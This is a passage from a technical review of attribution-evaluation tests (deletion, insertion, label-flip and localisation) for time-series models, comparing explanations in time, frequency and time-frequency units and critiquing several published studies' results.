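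The leak can be very large. Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With masks from one attribution method, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

Their remedy is Remove and Debias (ROAD), which estimates each missing pixel as a weighted average of its neighbours. The four direct neighbours each have weight 1/6, and the four diagonal ones each have weight 1/12. If neighbours are missing too, the method solves the equations for all missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a network cannot detect the filled pixels by their smoothness.

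Rong and colleagues judged ROAD by whether different versions of the test rank eight attribution methods similarly. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Comparison | Fixed fill colour | ROAD's filling |
|---|---|---|
| Highest scores first vs. lowest first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Highest scores first vs. lowest first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
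| With vs. without retraining, highest first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With vs. without retraining, lowest first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Rong and colleagues dropped retraining because it now made little difference to the rankings, and this cut computing time by about 99%. However, agreement between tests is weaker evidence than agreement with a known answer, because two tests can share a bias. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports such a bias in both ROAR and ROAD, linked to how blurry the maps are. The two removal orders should not always agree either. Rong and colleagues point out that a method may be especially good at finding irrelevant pixels, which improves its score under only one of the orders.

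ROAD works because neighbouring pixels resemble each other, with a correlation of 0.89 between direct neighbours on CIFAR-10. Neighbouring time points in a smooth signal resemble each other even more closely. If we remove the point at one crest of the 1 Hz wave and replace it with the average of its two neighbours, the new value is 0.998 instead of 1. If we remove ten points around the crest, a straight line across the gap still restores about 0.94 of the wave's height.

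The frequency components next to 1 Hz, however, are zero in this signal, so replacing the 1 Hz component with their average removes the wave completely. The same rule would therefore remove almost nothing when applied to the time map's top units, but everything when applied to the frequency map's top unit. ROAD reduces artefacts within one kind of unit, but it could widen the gap between scores for different kinds.

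### Fine-tuning on masked inputs

Continuing to train an existing model for a while on inputs with missing units takes less compute than retraining. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) does this with RoBERTa, a language model, by hiding words in its training texts. Performance did not decrease on any of 16 datasets, and a statistical test confirmed that texts with hidden words had become ordinary inputs for the model. The fidelity test can then examine the same fine-tuned model that people would use and explain, rather than a substitute retrained for the test.

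*F-Fidelity* (2024) evaluates attributions using a model fine-tuned on masked inputs. Random masks in training cannot reveal the class in the way Rong and colleagues described. To check the measure, the researchers degraded an attribution method's maps step by step with random changes, so they knew the correct ranking in advance. F-Fidelity recovered this ranking better than existing measures on images, time series and text. This is a stronger test than agreement between measures, although random degradation is only one way an attribution can be wrong.

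The same work also gives a reason not to compare F-Fidelity scores across units. It shows, in theory and in experiments, that the scores of a faithful attribution can be used to infer how many units the true explanation contains. For the 1 Hz wave, the true explanation contains one frequency but well over a hundred time points, so two perfectly faithful maps would get different scores because of their size.

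Fine-tuning could reduce the difference in artefacts between units if the training masked both time points and frequencies, so that the model was trained on inputs with either kind of unit missing. Researchers would still need to check that the model performs equally well with each kind of masking, using a check similar to the statistical test for RoBERTa. Differences in the number of relevant units would remain.

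### Separating the removal rule from the ranking

All these remedies try to make the altered inputs more natural. Another approach is to accept some damage but keep it from affecting the ranking of the methods. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) aim to do this in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*.

One way to reduce the removal rule's effect on the comparison is to run the deletion test twice with the same rule, first from the highest score down and then from the lowest score up, and subtract the first area under the curve (AUC) from the second. For the five-unit example, the correct ranking has a deletion AUC of 0.32 from the top and 0.68 from the bottom, a gap of 0.36. Suppose the removal rule lowers the output by an extra 0.1 at every step except the last. Both areas then fall by 0.08, to 0.24 and 0.60, but the gap stays at 0.36.

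The extra drop cancels only if it depends on the number of units removed and not on which ones. Wang and Wang's scattered pixels violate this condition, so the gap corrects for the average damage but not for the additional damage a particular map causes.

The gap does not make different units comparable either. For an additive model with non-negative contributions, removing units in the correct order gives an area of (1 − Gini)/2 from the top and (1 + Gini)/2 from the bottom, so the gap equals the Gini index of the contributions. For the 1 Hz wave, this index is far higher over frequencies than over time points, although both maps are correct and the linear model produces no artefacts.

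### Effects that depend on the class

Another artefact arises because a classifier has to assign some class even to a blank input. Deletion scores can then differ between classes even when the attributions are equally good, and averaging over a whole dataset can hide the difference. Suppose a heartbeat classifier gives a flat line a 90% probability of being normal. If the output changes steadily as units are removed, the deletion curve for a normal beat falls from 1 to 0.9, with an AUC of 0.95, while the curve for an abnormal beat falls from 1 to 0.1, with an AUC of 0.55.

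*Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) tested several removal rules with four datasets and five attribution methods, and found that the effect of a rule varied substantially between classes. Rules that worked well on average often had the largest differences between classes, and the best rule depended on the dataset and the network. The researchers propose a penalty for uneven results between classes, which needs no extra computation. They also suggest testing each input with several removal rules that push the prediction towards different classes.

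Results may differ between classes because of the test or because the attribution method really explains one class better than another. Baer (2025) investigates this in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, using artificial series whose distinguishing features occupy known time points. The experiments compare two scores for each class. The first compares the model's confidence after altering the most relevant points with its confidence after altering the least relevant ones. The second measures how well the attribution finds the known points. If only the first score differs between classes, the test is the more likely cause.

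A penalty for class differences helps in choosing a removal rule for one kind of unit. In comparisons between different kinds of unit, it can reveal a problem but not correct it. Deleting all the time points and deleting all the frequencies both end in the same blank signal, but the intermediate signals differ and may drift towards different classes.

Rezaei and Liu's results for FordA, which has two classes, probably contain an effect of this kind. For seven of the nine attribution methods, zeroing the relevant time points changed 51% or 52% of the ResNet's predictions. Zeroing probably sent almost every recording to the same class, so that predictions changed only for recordings from the other class. Such different methods are unlikely to agree this closely because they are equally faithful. Separate results for the two classes would show whether zeroing had this effect.

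## Published comparisons between time and frequency explanations

Several studies have used flipping or fidelity tests to score explanations of one model expressed in more than one kind of unit. For four of these studies, the table lists what the test removes, how it calculates the score, and whether the researchers also removed units at random. In all four, the model takes time points as input.

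| Study | Signals | Units removed | Score | Random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vielhaben and colleagues | Spoken digits | A growing share, highest scores first | Area under the curve | No |
| Rezaei and Liu | Eight datasets | Every unit with a non-negligible score | Share of predictions that change | No |
| *Time is Not Enough* | Nine datasets | The single top unit | Drop in the class probability | No |
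| Kechris and colleagues | Pulse recordings | The top 3.125%, 25% or 50% | Change in the predicted heart rate | Frequencies only |

### Spoken digits

Vielhaben and colleagues explained a network that recognised the digits in AudioMNIST with 96% accuracy. They ran deletion and insertion tests, setting missing units to zero, and plotted the probability of the correct digit against the share of units deleted or inserted. On these plots, 100% means 8,000 time points, 4,000 frequencies or 40,000 time-frequency cells.

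The table gives the areas under the curves. Gradient × input multiplies each unit's value by the gradient at the input, while integrated gradients uses the gradients along a path from a baseline to the input.

| Method | Insertion: frequency | Insertion: time | Insertion: time-freq. | Deletion: frequency | Deletion: time | Deletion: time-freq. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
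| Integrated gradients | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Gradient × input | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Sensitivity | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.59 |

The best unit depends on the attribution method. On the insertion test, time points score best with LRP and sensitivity, while time-frequency cells score best with the other two methods. Frequencies never come first alone in the eight comparisons, and their best result is a tie with time points on the deletion test with LRP. Yet Vielhaben and colleagues had called frequencies the most informative units because most frequency maps had low complexity.

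The widest gap is on the insertion test for integrated gradients, where frequencies score 0.60 and time points score 0.34. Both maps use the same average gradients, so this gap can't mean that the frequency map reflects the network better. On the deletion test, the same two maps score 0.32 and 0.35, so the gap appears mainly when the test builds a recording up from silence. A few hundred isolated samples sound like a series of clicks, whereas a few hundred frequencies make a continuous sound, which may be easier for the network to process.

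LRP's time map scores 0.73 on the same insertion test. Vielhaben and colleagues used an LRP rule in the convolutional layers that counts only positive contributions, and such rules tend to produce smoother maps. If LRP gives its high scores to neighbouring samples, the test adds unbroken stretches of speech instead of clicks. This explanation of the score is a guess, but one could check it by counting how many of the added samples are neighbours.

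Vielhaben and colleagues conclude that LRP is the most faithful method in every domain on both tests, followed by integrated gradients, gradient × input and sensitivity. In their table, however, sensitivity scores 0.51 for insertion over time points, well ahead of integrated gradients (0.34) and gradient × input (0.32). LRP and integrated gradients also tie at 0.31 for deletion over time-frequency cells. Apart from that tie, LRP always ranks first, but the order of the other three methods depends on the units.

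The study has no random-order curves. If the probability rose in a straight line from chance level (0.1) to 1, the insertion area would be 0.40 on the axis the researchers used. Integrated gradients over time points scores lower, at 0.34, but the network's real random-order curve may not be straight. Without that curve, we can't tell whether 0.34 is poor or ordinary for single samples.

Sensitivity's scores for frequencies and time-frequency cells are identical, as expected. Its time-frequency map repeats the frequency map in each of the ten windows, so the test zeroes the same frequency in all ten at almost the same point in the test. By the paper's formulas, this subtracts exactly the same wave as zeroing that frequency in the whole recording. Because the altered signals are the same, the area doesn't change even though there are ten times as many units.

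A later version of the paper appeared in *Pattern Recognition* in 2024, but the scores in the table come from the 2023 preprint. In the abstract of the journal version, Vielhaben and colleagues present the method as a way to compare models' strategies and find spurious correlations. They do not claim there that any domain is the most informative.

### The same recordings, a different axis

According to the table's caption, the areas are measured under curves whose horizontal axis has a square-root scale. On this scale, the first 1% of units takes up a tenth of the width and the first 25% takes up half, so the highest-scoring units affect the area much more than they would on a linear scale.

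The choice of axis scale can reverse a ranking. Suppose removing the top 1% of frequencies lowers the probability from 1 to 0.3, where it stays, while removing time points has no effect until 16% are gone, when the probability drops to 0.1 and stays there. On a linear axis, the deletion area is 0.31 for frequencies and 0.24 for time points, so time points score better because a smaller area is better. On a square-root axis, the areas are 0.37 and 0.46, so frequencies score better.

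Brüsch and colleagues ran a similar deletion test in their FreqRISE study. They used the same recordings and the same type of network, and replaced 5% to 95% of the units with zeros, in steps of 5%. They also tested a second network, which predicted the speaker's gender. A smaller area under the deletion curve indicates a better explanation.

| Method | Digit: time | Digit: frequency | Digit: time-freq. | Gender: time | Gender: frequency | Gender: time-freq. |
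|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.183 | 0.251 | 0.194 | 0.470 | 0.428 | 0.389 |
| LRP | 0.168 | 0.204 | 0.209 | 0.401 | 0.431 | 0.420 |
| RISE or FreqRISE | 0.212 | 0.147 | 0.125 | 0.399 | 0.414 | 0.525 |

Integrated gradients over time points had the worst digit deletion score of the three units in the earlier study but has the best one here. The axis may be the reason, because the first 5% of units covers 22% of a square-root axis, and Brüsch and colleagues took their first measurement only after removing that 5%. They also trained their own network and used shorter windows for the time-frequency cells, and either difference could have contributed.

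Frequencies are again never the best unit. Time points are best in four of the six comparisons and time-frequency cells in two. For FreqRISE, the best unit also depends on the task, with time-frequency cells best for digits and time points best for gender. Digit and gender scores are not comparable, because a network whose input has lost all its information is still right about half the time with two balanced classes, but only a tenth of the time with ten.

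Brüsch and colleagues plotted two useful controls, deletion in random order and deletion in order of amplitude. The amplitude order tests whether an attribution does better than removing the highest-amplitude parts of the signal first. But they plotted these controls only for frequencies and time-frequency cells, so the time scores have no controls to be compared with.

Kechris and colleagues later ran the same benchmark with cross-domain integrated gradients. For the digit network, they report a deletion area of 0.19 over frequencies and reprint a figure of 0.252 for ordinary integrated gradients with an inspection layer. With the DFT and an all-zero baseline, the two methods give mathematically identical attributions, so the difference of about 0.06 must come from the implementation, such as a different trained network, sample of recordings or number of integration steps. This difference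 is larger than the gaps in the table above between integrated gradients over time and over time-frequency cells (0.011) and between LRP over time and over frequencies (0.036).

The FreqRISE scores changed between versions of the work. Kechris and colleagues reprint a score of 0.423 for gender over time-frequency cells, whereas the workshop paper gives 0.525. With the older score, FreqRISE is clearly the worst of the three methods on that task, but with the newer one it is almost level with LRP.

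On the same benchmark, Kechris and colleagues obtained a digit score of 0.097 for the complex cepstrum and 0.099 for time-frequency cells. This difference of 0.002 is far too small to support their claim that the cepstrum is the best domain for digits. Wavelets had by far the lowest complexity and the worst faithfulness in both tasks, at 0.254 for digits and 0.603 for gender. The results table has no column for time points.

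### Counting changed predictions

Rezaei and Liu ran a label-flip test on eight datasets with two networks, a ResNet and an InceptionTime model, which applies filters of several lengths in parallel. They set every unit with a non-negligible score to zero and counted how many predictions changed. The test doesn't produce a curve because it removes all these units at once. The number of removed units depends on the map, and if the scores are spread over the whole signal, the test can remove nearly all of it.

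Their results look like strong support for frequencies. For the ResNet, zeroing frequencies changed more predictions than zeroing time points in 58 of the 72 combinations of dataset and attribution method. For InceptionTime, frequencies did better in 47 combinations, time points did better in 18, and seven were ties. But neither had an advantage for InceptionTime on the two heartbeat datasets, and time points did better for the ResNet on ElectricDevices with seven of the nine methods.

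On FordA, a two-class dataset, flipping features according to DeepLIFT's explanations of the ResNet changed 52% of predictions for time points and 97% for frequencies. The 52% is part of the cluster near 51% that probably reflects the class of a blank signal. The same cluster appears with two other kinds of unit, differences between neighbouring points and time points measured from the series minimum. For each, eight of the nine methods changed 51% or 52% of predictions.

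All three tests end with a flat line. The first zeroes every time point, which leaves the line at the average. The second does the same with values measured from the minimum, which leaves it at the minimum, and the third zeroes all the differences. If the network assigns all flat lines to one class, the score only measures how the recordings divide between the classes.

Other results fit this account:

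- InceptionTime also changed 42% of its FordA predictions for seven of the nine methods when time points were measured from the minimum.
- On GunPoint, another two-class dataset, InceptionTime changed 48% of its predictions for eight of the nine methods in that same test.
- On Earthquakes, which has two classes as well, five methods changed exactly 90% of the ResNet's predictions and exactly 15% of InceptionTime's when the units were differences.

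The Earthquakes result is the most informative. It would occur if the ResNet classified flat lines as the class it rarely predicts and InceptionTime classified them as the class it usually predicts. A reader who took the percentages at face value would conclude that the same five methods are excellent on one network and useless on the other.

Flattening the recordings cannot explain the 97% for frequencies on FordA. The ResNet would put every flat line in the same class, so only about half of its predictions could change, since the original predictions are split between two classes. Removing those frequencies must therefore have changed predictions from each class to the other, which is evidence that the selected frequencies matter to the ResNet.

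The printed formula may explain how this is possible, because it zeroes only units whose score is above a threshold. If the scores are signed, units that count against the predicted class remain in the signal and can push the prediction towards the other class. For time points, the same procedure leaves scattered fragments of the recording, which the network may classify much like a flat line. The 52% is therefore evidence only that this removal sends most recordings to one class, not that DeepLIFT's time map is wrong.

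The contrast is even larger on ECG5000, a set of heartbeats in five classes. Feature flipping with DeepLIFT changed 4% of the ResNet's predictions when the features were time points, 44% when they were frequencies and 100% when they were differences. It also changed 100% when the features were time points measured from the minimum. Changing what zero means is therefore enough for a perfect score, without using differences, although for DeepLIFT this affects both the removal rule and the attribution scores.

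Most other methods also scored close to 100% on ECG5000 with these two kinds of unit. This may be because the ResNet assigns flat lines to a class that it almost never predicts for real heartbeats, so almost any thorough removal would score nearly 100%. The 4% score needs a different explanation, because flattening a mixed set of heartbeats could hardly leave 96% of the predictions unchanged. The test may have removed too few points, or replacing them with the average may have preserved the shape of the beat. The results tables do not include the share of units removed for each map, which would help to settle this.

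InceptionTime's results on the same heartbeats were different. DeepLIFT changed 68% of the model's predictions over time points but only 43% over frequencies. On FordA, it changed 0% in all five spaces, which looks more like a failed calculation than an effect of the units.

### Removing one segment or one cell

*Time is Not Enough* introduces SpectralX, a framework that lets masking methods such as LIME and RISE score time-frequency cells. Its faithfulness score is the average drop in a class's probability when the single most important unit is removed, so higher scores are better. The researchers used nine datasets and three classifiers: a recurrent network, a ResNet and a transformer.

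A time unit in this test is a segment of 16 points, which the researchers set to zero. A time-frequency unit is one frequency in a 16-point window, and neighbouring windows overlap by half. FIA, the researchers' own method, scores units by inserting them, deleting them or combining the results of both.

| Method | Time | Time-frequency | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.139 | 0.146 | +0.007 |
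| KernelSHAP | 0.131 | 0.128 | −0.003 |
| RISE | 0.135 | 0.143 | +0.008 |
| FIA, insertion | 0.107 | 0.115 | +0.008 |
| FIA, deletion | 0.148 | 0.149 | +0.001 |
| FIA, combined | 0.147 | 0.154 | +0.007 |

Time-frequency cells score slightly better for five of the six methods. The standard deviations across the three classifiers range from 0.02 to 0.08, so every difference is well within the variation between them. The differences could still be reliable if they had the same sign for each classifier, but the averages do not show whether they did.

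The researchers argue that the test favors time points, because zeroing a segment removes every frequency in it while zeroing a cell removes only one. On this view, equal scores are a success for time-frequency explanations, since the smaller change had the same effect. The argument is reasonable, but its strength depends on how much of the signal each kind of zeroing removed, which the scores don't measure.

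The number of candidates also affects the comparison. A series of 512 points has 32 segments but more than 500 time-frequency cells. The top cell has the advantage of being picked from a much longer list, but the disadvantage of covering less of the signal. The test includes no random removals, so it can't show how large either effect is.

The score is sensitive to cell size, according to the study's own check on window length. On CinCECGTorso, a set of heart recordings, LIME scored 0.043 over cells from 16-point windows, 0.064 with 64-point windows and 0.155 with 128-point windows. RISE and the combined version of FIA increased by similar amounts. Longer windows raised the time-frequency score by about 0.11, more than ten times the largest difference between time and time-frequency in the table. A comparison of 128-point cells with 16-point segments would have strongly favored time-frequency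 units.

A more serious problem with the published numbers is that, in the results for individual datasets, the scores for Yoga, FordA, FordB and GunPointMaleFemale differ by the same amounts in 11 of the 13 rows. In those rows, FordA is 0.020 higher than Yoga, FordB is 0.010 lower and GunPointMaleFemale is 0.030 higher. LIME's advantage of 0.006 for time-frequency units is therefore the same on all four datasets.

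The scores for a fifth dataset, Strawberry, match the average over all nine datasets to three decimal places in all 13 rows. Separate measurements on different data would not produce either pattern. The patterns may come from a mistake in preparing the table, but the overall averages follow from these per-dataset scores, so the problem affects the main comparison too. Until somebody explains the patterns or repeats the experiment, these results can't support a conclusion about time and frequency.

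RISE's time-frequency score for one removed unit is also inconsistent between tables. It is 0.143 in the comparison with time and 0.128 in another table, where it equals KernelSHAP's score. With 0.128, RISE would score better over time points than over time-frequency units.

### Heart rate from a wrist sensor

Kechris and colleagues used integrated gradients over time points and over frequencies to explain KID-PPG, a network that estimates heart rate from a light sensor on the wrist. The recordings came from 15 people. For each explanation, they deleted the highest-scoring units, or kept only those, and measured how many beats per minute the predicted heart rate moved from its original value.

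| Share of units | 3.125% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deletion (larger change is better)** | | | |
| Top frequencies | 66.39 | 133.56 | 127.13 |
| Top time points | 10.13 | 50.86 | 104.84 |
| Random frequencies | 8.53 | 37.03 | 68.34 |
| **Insertion (smaller change is better)** | | | |
| Top frequencies | 37.98 | 20.08 | 9.86 |
| Top time points | 94.58 | 57.27 | 58.61 |
| Random frequencies | 123.71 | 100.39 | 66.67 |

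Deleting the top 3.125% of frequencies changed the prediction 6.6 times as much as deleting the top 3.125% of time points. The ratio fell to 2.6 at 25% and 1.2 at 50%, so how much better frequencies appear depends on the percentage deleted.

Removing the top frequencies changed the prediction nearly eight times as much as removing random ones, which is good evidence that the frequency map is informative. There is no such evidence for the time map, because Kechris and colleagues did not remove random time points. Comparing its 10.13 with the 8.53 for random frequencies does not show whether the map is better than chance. Removing random time points might change the prediction by only one or two beats, which would make 10.13 a good score, or by ten, which would make the map useless.

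Removing a small share of time points has little effect on a rhythm. In a window of 256 samples, for example, 3.125% is eight time points or four frequencies. A clean pulse signal consists mainly of a wave at the heart rate and a weaker one at twice that frequency, so removing four frequencies can remove much of the signal. If eight time points are removed instead, the rhythm is still plainly visible in the other 248.

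The two maps use the same average gradients, as they do for speech. The factor of 6.6 therefore means that a few frequencies hold much of the information the network uses, and that no equally small share of the time points ranked by this map does. It does not mean that integrated gradients explain the network better in the frequency domain. The result is valuable to somebody who wants to know whether the network relies on the heartbeat or the movement of the arm.

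The largest changes are harder to interpret. A shift of 134 beats per minute is more than most people's resting heart rate, so the network's predictions for these unfamiliar signals were probably implausible. Keeping only 3.125% of the frequencies, chosen at random, moved the prediction by 124 beats per minute, which is presumably close to the change an almost empty signal would produce. Deleting the top quarter of the frequencies moved it that far too, which would explain why deleting half had no greater effect.

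Kechris and colleagues also tested a seizure detector, with independent components as the units. Deleting the top component changed the seizure probability by 0.178 on average, compared with 0.008 for a random component. Keeping only the top component changed it by 0.070, compared with 0.440 for a random one. Random components are the right control because they are the same kind of unit as the top component. The results support the component map, but the experiment did not compare components with time points.

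### Adding up the changes

The same study used Cumulative Prediction Difference to compare explanations in different units. This score, from Jang and colleagues, adds up the change in the output after each removal. The time explanations came from TIMING, their variant of integrated gradients. The next table gives the scores for two ways of removing features, replacing them with an average or with zero. Higher scores are better.

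| Dataset | TIMING, time points | Fourier coefficients | Cepstrum coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAM (physical activity) | 0.463 / 0.602 | 0.207 / 0.624 | 1.183 / 1.230 |
| Boiler (machine faults) | 1.259 / 1.578 | 1.233 / 1.335 | 1.246 / 1.665 |
| Epilepsy (brain recordings) | 0.057 / 0.060 | 0.141 / 0.144 | 0.795 / 0.712 |
| Wafer (chip production) | 0.674 / 0.674 | 0.772 / 0.772 | 0.244 / 0.647 |
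| Freezer (power use) | 0.409 / 0.409 | 0.252 / 0.252 | 0.646 / 0.726 |

Fourier coefficients outperform TIMING in five of the ten comparisons. On PAM, the better method depends on the removal rule, because the Fourier score rises from 0.207 to 0.624 when removed values are replaced with zero instead of the average. Kechris and colleagues take the varied results as support for choosing the domain to suit the task. But TIMING and cross-domain integrated gradients are different methods, so the table doesn't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the unit. Ordinary integrated gradients over time points would have been the natural comparison.

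The number of removed units is also unclear, because the description of the test does not give one for each domain and refers instead to the protocol of Jang and colleagues, which counts time points. The number affects the score directly, since each further removal can only add to the total. Removing the same number of units from each domain would take out a larger share of the frequencies than of the time points. Removing the same share would mean only half as many removal steps for the frequencies, and so fewer changes to add up.

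The cepstrum has the highest score in seven of the ten comparisons, often by a wide margin, but removing its first coefficient, by setting it to zero, rescales the whole signal. This coefficient is the average of the logarithm of the spectrum. If the average is −3, removing it makes the signal about 20 times as strong. A classifier could easily change its output for such an input, even if the amplitude has nothing to do with the class.

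The end point also differs. Setting all the time points or all the Fourier coefficients to zero produces silence. Setting all the cepstrum coefficients to zero makes the logarithm zero at every frequency, so every frequency has a strength of 1 and the signal becomes a single spike. A cumulative score over cepstrum coefficients therefore tracks the model as the signal moves from the original towards a spike, which may cause much larger changes than moving towards silence.

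### What the four studies jointly support

The best-supported finding is about how few units a model's output depends on. For heart rate, a few frequencies affect the output far more than the same share of time points, and the control confirms that the effect is specific to those frequencies. For spoken digits, time points or time-frequency cells always do at least as well as frequencies. This makes sense because heart rate is close to a single frequency, while a spoken word is a sequence of sounds in which timing matters.

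Rezaei and Liu provide the broadest evidence for frequencies, and the 97% on FordA shows that not all of it is an artefact. But many of the time scores that frequencies beat probably reflect the class the model assigns to a flat line. Their tally therefore supports the claim that zeroing frequencies changes predictions more strongly than the claim that time maps are unfaithful.

None of the four studies shows that frequency explanations are more faithful than time explanations. In the speech and heart-rate comparisons that use integrated gradients, the two maps contain the same estimate of the model, so any gap in their scores must come from the units or how they were removed. Where the attribution methods work separately in each domain, as in *Time is Not Enough*, one map could be more faithful than the other, but the reported differences are tiny and the numbers behind them are doubtful.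 None of the four studies removed random units in both domains, which is the minimum needed to tell whether a score reflects a good map or an easy test.

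## Synthetic tasks where the relevant units are known

Flipping tests have to alter the signal because nobody knows in advance which units a trained network relies on. The alternative, a localisation test, is to build data in which only certain units reveal the class, train a network on it until it is nearly always right, and check whether the attribution gives those units the highest scores. The network receives only unaltered inputs, so the test needs no removal rule and causes no artefacts.

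### Four frequencies and sixteen classes

Vielhaben and colleagues built signals of 2,560 points by summing waves with random phases and adding a little noise. Each wave completes fewer than 60 cycles in the signal. (The paper's formula divides by the number of cycles where it should multiply, presumably a misprint.) A signal's class depends on which of four frequencies it contains, those with 5, 16, 32 and 53 cycles, which gives 16 classes, including one with none of the four. A small network that takes time points as input reached 99.9% accuracy after training on a million signals.

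The localisation score λ is the share of the positive relevance that falls on the target frequencies *k*\*:

$$\lambda=\frac{\sum_{k\in k^*}R_k}{\sum_{k:\,R_k>0}R_k}.$$

The table gives averages over 1,000 test signals. LRP, integrated gradients and gradient × input share a column because their scores were equal.

| Units | Low noise: three methods | Low noise: sensitivity | High noise: three methods | High noise: sensitivity |
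|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequencies | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Time-frequency, window 1/2 of the signal | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Time-frequency, window 1/4 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| Time-frequency, window 1/10 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.46 |

The three methods agree because the network is nearly linear, and they give identical attributions for a linear model. The task is therefore poorly suited to comparing methods, but it does isolate the effect of the units. The network and the signals stay the same down each column, while λ falls from 0.94 to 0.36.

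Vielhaben and colleagues attribute the fall to the poor frequency resolution of short windows. When a window covers a tenth of a wave, only about a tenth of the energy in that piece stays at the wave's frequency, and the rest leaks into other frequencies. Energy also leaks into the targets' cells, so the cell for 16 cycles picks up energy from waves with 12 or 20 cycles that don't affect the class.

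The paper's formulas imply something stronger. The network's coefficient for a frequency is the same in every window, and the windows add up to the whole signal. Adding up one frequency's relevance over all windows *m* therefore returns the frequency map:

$$\sum_m R_{m,k}=R_k.$$

The numerator of λ is therefore the same in every row, and only the denominator grows. It grows because leakage gives a frequency positive relevance in some windows and negative relevance in others, and λ includes only the positive part. With the shortest windows, the positive relevance must be about 2.6 times as large as in the frequency map. So a map that scores 0.36 can contain all the information in a map that scores 0.94.

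Sensitivity ignores the signal, so leakage doesn't affect it. It is the worst of the four methods in most rows but the best with the shortest windows. The ranking of methods can therefore depend on the unit, even when the answer is known.

The 0.94 may be the highest possible score. Signals with none of the four target frequencies have no relevant frequencies to highlight, so their λ is close to 0. If the average includes these signals and all 16 classes are equally common, the best possible average λ is about 15/16, or 0.94.

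### Noise

Vielhaben and colleagues trained a second network on signals with stronger noise (a standard deviation of 0.8 instead of 0.01). The network was 99.7% accurate, but λ over frequencies fell to 0.80. The gap disappeared when they counted only frequencies up to 60 cycles, so the missing relevance was on frequencies that contained only noise. There are about 1,220 of these, and their many tiny positive scores add up. A lower sampling rate would have removed most of these frequencies and probably raised λ.

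That relevance is not necessarily an error. If the noise slightly changes the network's output, a faithful map should show it.

Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues (2024) repeated the task in *FreqRISE* with 10 to 50 waves of equal amplitude per signal, and found a case where the attribution method does matter. They scored each map by the share of its *K* highest-scoring frequencies that are targets, where *K* is the number of target frequencies in the signal.

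Integrated gradients and LRP both reached 99.1% for a network trained with little noise, but fell to 52.4% and 63.8%, respectively, for a network trained with strong noise. FreqRISE reached 100% for both networks. Both networks classified every test signal correctly. The test signals had no added noise, so input noise cannot explain the drop.

The rank score ignores the size of the scores, and here it would differ sharply from λ. FreqRISE's maps had an entropy of 7.09, close to the maximum of 7.16 for 1,281 frequencies. At that entropy, four frequencies can hold at most about 4% of the total, so even a map with a perfect rank score would have a λ of about 0.04 or less.

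Brüsch and colleagues lowered the entropy to 1.17 by setting the lowest 99.7% of the scores to zero, which leaves about four frequencies. Someone explaining a real model would not know to keep four.

### Bands instead of single frequencies

The synthetic signals in *FLEXtime* are more lifelike. Brüsch and colleagues divided the frequency axis into 32 equal bands and filled one to ten of them with 20 waves each, strongest around a peak inside the band. Four of the bands determine the class, again in 16 combinations. The researchers trained five convolutional networks on 10,000 signals each.

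They measured precision, the share of the marked frequencies that lie in relevant bands, and recall, the share of the relevant frequencies that the map marks. Both depend on the score threshold for marking a frequency, so they took the areas under the precision and recall curves over all thresholds. The area under the precision-recall curve depends only on the order of the scores.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Precision-recall area |
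|---|---|---|---|
| FLEXtime | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| FreqRISE | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.62 |
| FreqMask | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.10 |

A different method ranks first in each column, although FLEXtime and FreqRISE do not differ significantly in the last one. FreqMask's area of 0.10 is barely above the roughly 0.07 expected from a random order.

The recall of 0.09 for integrated gradients is very low partly because recall depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. Suppose a relevant band has ten frequencies, and a map gives the peak a score of 1, the other nine a score of 0.1 and everything else 0. The map ranks every relevant frequency above the rest, but at most thresholds it marks only the peak, so its recall area is 0.19. Integrated gradients tends to produce such maps because it multiplies each score by the strength of the wave, which is low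 at the edges of a band.

The definition of the right answer also favors FLEXtime, whose filters mark whole bands. A network could solve the task using only the middle of each band, and a map that correctly marked only the middle would then lose recall. In one example, FLEXtime marked the entire relevant region and some of its surroundings because its filters have a fixed width.

In their later test of time-frequency maps, where each signal has few relevant coefficients, Frehr and colleagues replaced the areas under the precision and recall curves with the area under the precision-recall curve and a rank score.

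### Building the model instead of the data

Researchers who train a network on a synthetic task know which units reveal the class but have to assume that the network uses them. If the map misses those units, the map may be wrong or the network may rely on other units. Kechris and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by setting the weights of their two-filter network by hand.

They fed each filter pure waves at many frequencies and compared the peak of the frequency map with the filter's known strength at that frequency. The two matched, but because each input contained only one frequency, the match mainly confirms that the code works.

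Even when we build a model by hand, we may know which units matter but not how much each contributes. Suppose the low channel receives a 1.5 Hz wave and a 2 Hz wave, both of amplitude 1. Either wave alone gives an output of 0.318, but together they give only about 0.405, because crests of one partly cancel troughs of the other. The 2 Hz wave contributes 0.318 if we add it to a zero signal and 0.087 if we add it to the other wave. Integrated gradients gives it about 0.203. We can still use such a model to test whether an explanation locates the relevant units, but we have to choose one of these definitions before we can test the exact scores.

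### When the map and the answer use different units

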